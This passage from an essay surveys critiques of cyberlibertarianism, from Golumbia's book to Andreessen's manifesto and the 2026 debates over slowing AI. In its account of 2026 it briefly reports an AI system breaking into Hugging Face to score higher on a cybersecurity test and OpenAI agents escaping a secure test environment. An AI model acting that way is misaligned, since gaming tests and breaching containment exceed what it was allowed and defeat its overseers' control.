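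Patrick Anderson, who wrote a book on the cypherpunks (activists who promote encryption as a defence against state power), attacked both terms in his review for Logos. Golumbia calls the journalist Glenn Greenwald syncretic for wanting Democrats and Republicans to block an extension of the Patriot Act, a US surveillance law, together. But Golumbia praises bipartisanship when both parties support SOPA. Anderson concludes that Golumbia considers such an alliance democracy or fascism depending on whether he likes its cause.

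The word "inchoate" is the bigger problem. Suppose a campaigner for encryption says she wants strong public regulation of Google. On Golumbia's theory, she is either concealing her politics or unaware of them. If she had said the opposite, she would have confirmed the theory, so nothing she says can count against it. Anderson thinks this gave Golumbia a licence not to read the people he was writing about. Even Galloway, an admirer, says in *The Uses of Disorder* that when readers accepted the evidence but resisted the conclusion, Golumbia made their resistance part of his argument by treating it as another effect of the ideology.

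One could test the thesis by looking at which laws people fought and who paid for the campaign, rather than at what they secretly believe. Golumbia does some of this. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found him most persuasive on how "digital rights" rhetoric helps businesses block regulation, and mentioned his observation that the Electronic Frontier Foundation often denounces government surveillance while keeping quiet about companies that sell users' data. But the reviewer found his evidence that industry was behind such groups circumstantial, and complained that he blames Google for SOPA's defeat without saying how he knows.

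Golumbia gives a whole chapter to Section 230, the 1996 US provision under which websites generally can't be sued for what their users post. He goes through its history and treats resistance to changing it as typical cyberlibertarian hostility to democratic control. The example is awkward because defending Section 230 means defending the decision of an elected legislature. Congress passed it as part of the same telecommunications law that provoked Barlow's Declaration. The better complaint is that it limits lawsuits, which are one of the ordinary ways a society makes businesses answer for harm. Anderson says that Golumbia hardly argues the point and mostly labels his opponents right-wing.

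Anderson calls the chapter on the printing press perhaps the only decent one in the book. Enthusiasts often say that Gutenberg's press broke the clergy's monopoly on scripture and that the internet will do the same to today's gatekeepers. Golumbia replies that they misdescribe the effects of both technologies and present a complicated, disputed history as settled in a way that suits them. The analogy also likens regulators to the medieval Church before anyone has examined what they want to regulate.

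### Errors, admirers and a missing alternative

The most damaging criticisms in Anderson's review concern accuracy. Golumbia discusses Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), for about forty pages without citing Snowden's memoir or other writings. Golumbia says that a federal appeals court found the NSA's bulk collection of phone records constitutional in *Hepting v. AT&T*. The court never ruled on that question in *Hepting*, which ended after Congress gave telephone companies retroactive immunity, and the article Golumbia cites is about a different case. He also uses *United States v. Moalin* to argue that the surveillance did no harm, although the judges in that case held that the phone-records programme had broken the law.

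Anderson is not a neutral reader, since Golumbia cites one of his articles and, Anderson says, reverses its meaning. But the court rulings are public, so readers can check for themselves whether Golumbia got them wrong. The mistakes concern surveillance, so much of the argument about deregulation could still hold, but they make it unwise to rely on the book's facts without checking them.

*Hepting* also illustrates Anderson's complaint that Golumbia lumps technology firms together with activists who fight them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation brought that case against AT&T on behalf of the company's customers, yet Golumbia puts the foundation under the same heading as Facebook and Google. He was more careful about such differences in his first book, *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009). Arguments about AI need the same care, because a legislator would have good reason to treat a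 volunteer who releases a small model for free differently from a company with billions of dollars in data centres, even if both oppose a licensing law.

Anderson's other main objection is that Golumbia accuses everyone else of undermining "democracy" but never defines it. Galloway describes Golumbia's ideal as a robust democratic state with strong public institutions and educated citizens. That description is enough to distinguish Golumbia's view from Barlow's, but it doesn't help with preemption, where voters elect both Congress and the state legislatures and the dispute is over which should decide.

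Galloway, who writes about philosophy and technology, thinks the book's chief merit is that it doesn't mistake decentralisation for freedom. International bodies set the standards for the internet's seemingly ungoverned protocols, and an enormous amount of the network runs on Amazon's servers alone. Decentralisation organises authority differently rather than removing it. Galloway is also impressed by how many pioneers of computing Golumbia shows to have been on the right, and thinks a list of the socialists among them would be very short. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because people can use a tool for purposes its inventor would have hated. Galloway balked at some of what Golumbia says about open-source software and hackers.

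The reviewer at DataEthics.eu, who describes himself as a fanboy of the internet for most of his life, had wondered how technology executives could submit to Donald Trump. He found an answer in Golumbia's argument that the early internet's ideals were hostile to democratic institutions from the start, which meant the executives had not betrayed them. If so, people who hope to rescue democracy by decentralising the internet again are proposing more of what harmed it. This warning is useful, but the reviewer found it hard to see what Golumbia wanted instead.

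Golumbia names some remedies, ranging from licensing, which means a firm needs permission before it can operate, through heavy regulation to outright abolition. He says much less about how to choose among them. The epilogue, "Computers without Cyberlibertarianism", takes up at most four pages of a book of nearly five hundred.

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Golumbia published an essay called "ChatGPT Should Not Exist", a title that goes much further than calling for a licence. The essay is listed in the show notes to the Tech Won't Save Us episode *The Problem With Cyberlibertarianism w/ Chris Gilliard*. His book, published two years later, contained no serious discussion of AI, which Galloway attributes to the size of the subject.

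### Who applies the critiques to AI

Galloway makes up for the omission by calling current AI "inherently cyberlibertarian" because it needs enormous amounts of supposedly free data. Companies take this data under the American doctrine of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Stallman used to explain that free software was free as in free speech, not free beer. Galloway says that AI companies have turned the speech into beer and are the only ones drinking it. This fits Golumbia's hostility to campaigns against copyright, but "inherently" is too strong, because a company could build AI and pay for all its training data.

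Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, builds on Barbrook and Cameron. He compares Newt Gingrich's appearance on the cover of *Wired* in August 1995 with the technology executives who stood behind Trump at his second inauguration. During Trump's first term, employees staged walkouts and forced their companies to abandon military and immigration contracts. By 2025 the companies had laid off many of the staff who policed their platforms, and competition with China had become a reason to welcome military work. Schneider thinks this is possible because of "innovation amnesia", the habit of forgetting earlier social arrangements once a new technology undermines them. His examples include ride-hailing apps that break labour laws in places that could have built decent public transport.

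Schneider's best evidence is Andreessen's remark to the *New York Times* that "The Californian ideology was real and correct". Critics rarely get such an admission, and Golumbia had to infer the sympathies of his "inchoate" opponents from hints. The remark does not show that Andreessen accepts Barbrook and Cameron's account of the ideology, least of all their claim that it depends on public money and other people's labour.

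A course text from USC traces cyberlibertarianism back to the cybernetics of the 1940s. Norbert Wiener argued that machines and living things both regulate themselves by feedback, as a thermostat does, and Claude Shannon showed how to measure information without regard to its meaning. People could then think of society as a system of information flows and of freedom as uninterrupted flow. According to the text, 1990s cyberlibertarians applied this idea to the internet, and their successors apply it to AI. The text compares Barlow's rapture about cyberspace with how Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, talks about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. It also cites OpenAI's advice that investors treat their money as something like a donation, since nobody knows what role money will play after AGI.

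The tone is similar, but tone is a poor guide to the policies someone supports. Someone could believe all of OpenAI's advice and still want the government to license AI immediately. Many of the people who most fear AI use the same apocalyptic language and ask for the strictest rules.

Metcalf is more concerned with power than with tone. He defines accelerationism as a strategy of hastening the collapse of existing institutions, and traces it from the philosopher Nick Land through Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants a chief executive to rule America as a monarch, to Verdon and Andreessen. He sees the strategy at work in the second Trump administration in DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation, which slashed the civil service and began replacing it with AI systems. His most telling quotation comes from the investor Peter Thiel, who said in 2010 that technology might let people change the world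 without having to persuade those who would never agree, and called it an "incredible alternative to politics".

Metcalf says the whole movement wants authoritarian rule by machines, but his evidence for this is much stronger for Yarvin than for Andreessen. He concedes that one could call the alliance "irredeemably incoherent". DOGE is also an odd case for a critique of libertarianism, since Musk was using the power of the presidency. Metcalf's account most resembles Golumbia's last chapter, on cyberlibertarianism and the far right, though he doesn't cite it. Metcalf works at Data & Society, a research institute that Golumbia had counted among the cyberlibertarians.

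Ecological economics comes closest to supplying the missing alternative. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) start from the technical problem of making AI do what people intend. They argue that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth is unlikely to serve human wellbeing, however good the engineering. Their main worry about e/acc is its "blind faith in markets", which they compare to managing a twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. They would govern AI as a commons, cap the energy that data centres use, let citizens' assemblies deliberate on policy and turn the core AI laboratories into non-profits. These proposals don't come from Winner, but they answer his question about who should own a new technology and restore the commons he found missing from the Magna Carta.

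O'Neill and colleagues argue that developing AGI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. This step is weak because companies train models to predict text and score well on tasks, and neither makes GDP the model's goal. A simpler version of the worry is that companies competing for profit will rush their safety work. O'Neill and colleagues also reject technological determinism but later write that "AGI is coming", so deterministic claims aren't limited to Andreessen's side.

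### Andreessen's manifesto and Winner's four features

These writers mostly point to similarities between the 1990s and now. A closer check is whether "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" has each of Winner's four features of cyberlibertarianism.

Technological determinism only partly describes Andreessen's view. Schneider quotes him as saying that the machine of technology and capital "spirals continuously upward", which sounds like a process that nobody steers. But in a passage that Metcalf reproduces, Andreessen also calls for the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" to ensure that the Law of Accelerating Returns comes true. This law is the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that technical progress keeps speeding up because each advance helps to produce the next. If it were a law of nature, it wouldn't need deliberate propulsion. Andreessen seems to fear that politics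 could stop the spiral, which would explain why he lists enemies.

Andreessen's views also fit radical individualism only partly. When he writes that "All the machines work for us", he means humanity, whereas the Magna Carta's hero was a lone hacker who broke the rules. DataEthics.eu reads Andreessen as saying that strong technology leaders should oversee acceleration instead of bureaucratic politicians. If that's right, he gives most weight to the freedom of people who run companies, and Winner's complaint about giving firms the rights of persons still applies.

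Andreessen fits the free-market part of Golumbia's argument well. He calls the engine of progress a "techno-capital machine of markets and innovation", and O'Neill and colleagues identify as one of his main claims that free markets are the most effective way to organise a technological society. Andreessen goes further than Dyson and her co-authors, who kept a place for antitrust law.

The promise of community and democracy fits Andreessen's argument poorly. He says that the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is", by which he means that it will make people richer and more capable. He thinks that technologically strong democracies protect liberty, mainly against autocratic rivals, but he doesn't predict, as the enthusiasts of the 1990s did, that ordinary people will have more say in how they are governed.

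Winner and Golumbia thought that promise attracted people who would otherwise have distrusted the economics. Andreessen offers such people very little, so Golumbia's theory of hidden politics and unwitting followers has little to explain in his case. The short definition in Golumbia's book fits him much better, because if slowing AI is a form of murder, as he claims, a democratic government can have no legitimate reason to do it.

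## Where the two sides disagree, and what the evidence shows

Critics often quote Andreessen as though he spoke for everyone who runs or funds an AI company. Rebutting his manifesto answers most of the industry only if other AI leaders share his outlook; otherwise, critics have to argue with each of them separately.

### Do AI leaders share one ideology?

Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied this systematically in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. He defined an "AI executive elite" of 19 people: chief executives and chief technology officers at the largest generative AI companies and the chip-maker Nvidia, managing partners of big venture capital firms with money in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. He found 32 essays, opinion pieces and book chapters that members had published since 2017, and kept two by each of the seven authors who had written the most and most often.

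He then coded the 14 texts sentence by sentence for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. Twelve codes mark sentences that express it, such as "Utopian Future" or "Progress Driver" (treating technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress). Twelve opposite codes mark sentences that contradict it. Ten more record how the writer responds to worries about AI, for example by dismissing them or proposing a remedy.

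Pérez-Urbina turns the counts into rates per 1,000 words, gives each code a weight of 1 or 2, and adds them up into a score for the doctrine (PRO) and a score against it (ANTI). Two measures follow:

$$\text{Adherence} = \text{PRO} - \text{ANTI} \qquad\qquad \text{Balance} = \frac{\min(\text{PRO}, \text{ANTI})}{\text{PRO} + \text{ANTI}}$$

In his worked example, a 2,000-word text has six "Progress Driver" sentences (weight 2) and four that put efficiency first (weight 1). Per 1,000 words, these score 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. Responses that reinforce the doctrine add 2, so PRO is 10. Contradictions of the doctrine add 1 and critical responses add 4, so ANTI is 5. Adherence is 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5/15, or about 0.33, on a scale from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

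Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress, but otherwise they varied a lot. Both of Andreessen's texts were extremely one-sided in their enthusiasm, while Anthropic head Dario Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy were heavily one-sided in the other direction. Some authors changed over time, such as Google's Sundar Pichai, who leaned slightly against the doctrine in 2020 and strongly towards it in 2025.

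The scores depend on weights that Pérez-Urbina chose himself, and he calls them heuristics that don't measure anyone's beliefs. Some of the codes are also harsh. An executive who answers a worry with a technical fix scores as more doctrinaire even if the fix works, and so does one who correctly refutes a worry. The bigger problem for critics of cyberlibertarianism is that the codes measure faith in technology, not views on markets or the state. Someone can expect AI to cure most diseases and still want a federal agency to license it. The ten texts show that many of these people have the same hopes, but not that they have the same politics.

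In 2026 their politics visibly diverged. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. The same month, an AI system broke into the company Hugging Face while trying, on its own initiative, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Sam Altman of OpenAI as a leading proponent of acceleration, but after the break-in he said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

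On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing for slower AI development and warning that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed within nine hours. Zuckerberg did not agree, and thought market forces and competition would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

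All six men belong to Pérez-Urbina's group of 19, and they split four to two on whether the industry should slow down. This split would have been hard to predict from the texts he selected, because Musk and Hassabis had published nothing that met his criteria, and one of Altman's essays from 2024 was among the most enthusiastic in the set.

Public statements are easy to make. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Two weeks later OpenAI paused training, for the second time that year, after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. The pause is some evidence of sincerity, though stopping after an accident is easier than giving up a lead when nothing has gone wrong.

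Four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions worth less. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman had replied that the work need not wait for one. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs object only to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself. A court will have to decide whether several executives agreeing in public on the same day counts as an agreement under antitrust law.

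Nick Rowley, the lawyer for the plaintiffs suing to stop a coordinated slowdown, said that AI "could kill us all" if for-profit companies controlled its safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs' side therefore shares some of the fear behind the slowdown. A better study of AI leaders' ideology would code what they say about markets and government, include interviews and short posts, and compare the results with what their companies lobby for.

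### Is the programme libertarian at all?

People who oppose AI rules often warn about the dangers of government, but the industry also gets a lot from it. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories, and in August 2025 the federal government turned some of its support for Intel into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. The Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer. The Trump administration has offered federal land for data centres and their power plants, and it publicly backed a $500 billion investment in AI led by OpenAI. Supporters of preemption also want the federal government to overrule elected state governments.

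A libertarian can defend more of this than critics usually admit. Someone who thinks a state law violates people's freedom has no reason to oppose a federal law that removes it, and nearly all libertarians accept that an army has to buy goods and services. The military contracts are also weak evidence about the deregulatory side in particular, because Anthropic took one and supports stronger AI rules. Grants and government shareholdings are much harder to reconcile with free-market principles. But the CHIPS Act was Joe Biden's policy and the Intel stake was Donald Trump's, and neither president was trying to implement Andreessen's manifesto.

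Sobel and Grimmelmann point out in their draft paper *No Mods, No Masters* (2025) that AI firms resist copyright claims that would restrict the training of their models, yet rely on trade secrets and complain when competitors extract information from those models to build their own. A libertarian could support intellectual property, as Ayn Rand did, or oppose it, as Barlow did, but wanting it only for one's own work is just a business interest.

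Mike Brock, a former executive at the payments company Block, thinks e/acc is the opposite of libertarian and calls it fascist. In Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, he argues that people who believe technology follows a fixed path have no reason to let anyone vote on it. To them, disagreement is an error or worse, and the movement calls its critics "decels".

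Brock is right that determinism leaves little for democracy to decide, but that alone doesn't justify a charge of authoritarianism. Insulting critics isn't coercing them, and Andreessen names authoritarianism, statism and central planning among his enemies. Brock's one example of coercion is the Trump administration's use of tariffs to make other countries accept Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. If that description is fair, it shows a government bullying other governments to benefit a company, which e/acc's founders never proposed.

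Golumbia's short definition of cyberlibertarianism, as the view that democracies can't or shouldn't oversee digital technology, avoids much of the difficulty because it is compatible with subsidies and contracts that come without oversight. But under this definition, calling people cyberlibertarian doesn't indicate how large or powerful they want the state to be, and most readers will assume that it does. One way to tell the two positions apart is to attach conditions to public money, such as independent safety tests. A consistent libertarian would refuse the money, whereas someone who only dislikes oversight would take it and fight the conditions.

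Golumbia counted Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, among the cyberlibertarians. Brock's essay may not reflect Masnick's opinion, because Brock was a guest on the site, which reprinted the piece from his newsletter. But Techdirt, which Golumbia assigned to the movement, still published a fierce attack on e/acc, and this supports Anderson's complaint that Golumbia lumped opponents together. Masnick has also spent years documenting how internet companies that promise users freedom from rules end up writing their own.

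### What the internet precedent shows

Thierer and others who want light regulation of AI often point to the 1990s. In 1997, a year after Congress passed Section 230, the Clinton administration issued the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. This policy statement held that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions, and that any necessary rules should be minimal, predictable and simple. America went on to produce Google and Facebook, and Amazon grew into a worldwide business, while Europe, which regulated more, produced few companies of that size.

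This is good evidence that light rules didn't prevent growth and may well have helped. Sites that depend on users' posts could hardly have survived without Section 230's protection from lawsuits. But the United States also had far more venture capital than Europe, a huge market in one language, and decades of public spending on computing. China built its own internet giants under heavy government censorship, so light regulation can't have been necessary.

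American internet companies also had laws to follow as they grew. Section 230 left federal criminal law and intellectual property law in force, and in 1998 Congress passed statutes on online copyright and children's privacy. Some of the companies' freedom also came from government. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules that had provoked Barlow's Declaration. The precedent therefore supports having a few well-chosen rules more than having none. Section 230, the most important of those rules, may not protect AI companies, because it covers what other people post, and a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product.

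Critics of the precedent point to the market concentration that followed. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, though another decided in 2025 that the government had failed to prove its monopoly case against Meta. It's unclear how much of the concentration came from light regulation. Search engines and social networks improve as more people use them, which favours the leader under almost any rules, and Section 230 probably helped small sites most because they could least afford to be sued. Merger policy is a more likely cause. Regulators could have challenged Google's purchases of YouTube and the advertising firm DoubleClick, and Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but they let the deals through. Dyson and her co-authors had expected antitrust law to replace other regulation, but for a long time nobody enforced it very aggressively.

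The companies also acquired a kind of power that was not predicted in the 1990s manifestos. *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes social media firms as private bureaucracies that govern their users arbitrarily and without due process. Cohen argues in *Internet Utopianism and the Practical Inevitability of Law* that existing law did lose much of its force online, as Barlow predicted, but that this included the guarantees of people's fundamental rights, which he never intended.

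Sobel and Grimmelmann try to explain why this keeps happening by comparing it to the evolution of crabs. Several unrelated groups of crustaceans have evolved a crab's flat shell and tucked-in tail, presumably because the shape works. Similarly, they argue, any community that grows large enough will have disputes, and bureaucracy is the form of organisation that can settle them in large numbers. One early Facebook employee recalled that moderators could remove whatever "makes you feel bad in your gut". By 2024 Facebook's parent company had about 15,000 people reviewing content under long written rules. Parler, a social network that promised "no censorship" in 2020, was soon removing posts for being vulgar or rude.

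The clearest case is The DAO, an investment fund set up in 2016 to run entirely on code, with no managers. An attacker found a bug and drained tens of millions of dollars. Under the fund's own principles, this was arguably a valid transaction because the code allowed it. Leading developers of Ethereum, the cryptocurrency network the fund ran on, met in an online chat and persuaded exchanges to stop trading. Most of the community then moved to a new version of the ledger in which the attacker no longer had the money.

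Some of the other examples fit less well. Libertarians tried to found a republic called Minerva on a South Pacific reef in the 1970s, but Tonga seized it before it had any society to govern. Protests by local people helped end a plan for floating islands in French Polynesia. These projects failed because somebody else already had a claim to the place, so they are weak evidence on whether communities inevitably turn into bureaucracies. The draft also lacks its planned section on legal history, where Sobel and Grimmelmann mean to show the same development in English courts.

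Still, their main examples are enough to show that removing public rules from a large online service leaves private ones in place. The same applies to AI, because whoever trains a chatbot decides what it will refuse to do and how it treats contested subjects. Sobel and Grimmelmann cite reports from July 2025 that Musk's chatbot, Grok, was looking up Musk's opinions before answering questions. This doesn't mean the government should write those rules. American free-speech law would forbid many of them, and a company with competitors may do less damage with a bad rule than a legislature would. But supporters of deregulation have to acknowledge that companies are making rules and defend leaving that power to them.

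The internet developed only once, so people will keep arguing about what caused what. Researchers could get better evidence on AI if states adopted different rules, because they could then compare investment, prices and harms across those states. Federal preemption would remove most of those differences before researchers could measure their effects.

### Does exposing an ideology refute a policy?

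Much of the writing against cyberlibertarianism comes close to the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of how someone came to believe it. Critics say that Andreessen absorbed his views in the Silicon Valley of the 1990s and that these views suit a man whose firm invests in AI start-ups. Even if the critics are right, he could still be right that a licensing law would keep small companies out of the market.

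Motive matters more when the public has to take somebody's word. If a company says its newest model is safe and nobody outside can test it, the company's interest in selling the model is a good reason to demand the test results. But anyone can check Andreessen's argument about licences without trusting him. Knowing a person's ideology can also suggest what to look for. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" was the only one of Pérez-Urbina's 14 texts that acknowledged no concerns about AI, so a careful reader will want to know what costs it leaves out. Somebody still has to find those costs, since they are what would count against the policy.

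Andreessen's allies also question their opponents' motives. Sacks suspected Amodei of wanting regulation in order to capture it, and Trump has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Neither accusation bears on whether AI agents might escape human control. Sacks did at least say he would change his mind if the companies slowed down by themselves.

In 13 of the 14 texts Pérez-Urbina studied, the author admitted some risk and then justified it, played it down or proposed a solution, usually a technical one. He calls this pattern "insidious". He puts writers such as Amodei, who combine high hopes with real proposals for governing AI, in a milder category, "Benign Techno-Optimism", but he suspects that this too may help the industry stay in charge of its own oversight. On this reading, executives get little credit for admitting the risks, though denying them would count against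 them. Pérez-Urbina proposes comparing what companies say with how they design products and what they lobby for, which would be better evidence than the wording of their essays.

Most of the critique doesn't apply to people who want AI regulated because it might be catastrophic, since they don't trust markets to make AI safe and they ask democratic governments to act. The charge of technological determinism can apply to them, however. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, while AI advances "at a lightning pace". He treats the speed of AI as a fact that politics must adapt to, although his own company helps to set it. In his September essay, he treats speed as a choice within limits, since he thinks democracies can't safely slow down by more than their lead over China.

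Winner's question about who gets to decide applies more directly to them. Amodei wanted the government to allow companies to talk to each other about safety, but said it wouldn't need to take part. If the danger is as great as he says, a private agreement with an antitrust waiver may be the fastest way to reduce it. But the agreement would also let a handful of firms decide how fast everyone gets a technology that affects everyone. Winner objected to this sort of private power when the firms were cable and telephone companies. Publicly enforced laws would meet his objection.

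Even a public law could entrench large firms, as Andreessen warns. When Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites dropped small technology vendors more readily than they dropped Google. Exempting small developers from AI rules addresses much of this problem, but it helps less with a coordinated slowdown, which could keep the leading companies in their current order if it also held back anyone trying to catch up. Whether people accept that risk may depend on how likely they think catastrophe is, and we can't determine that likelihood by studying either side's ideology. The effect on competition is easier to measure. California and New York have passed laws aimed at the largest developers, and if those laws stay in force, it should become clear within a few years whether new companies are still entering the market.
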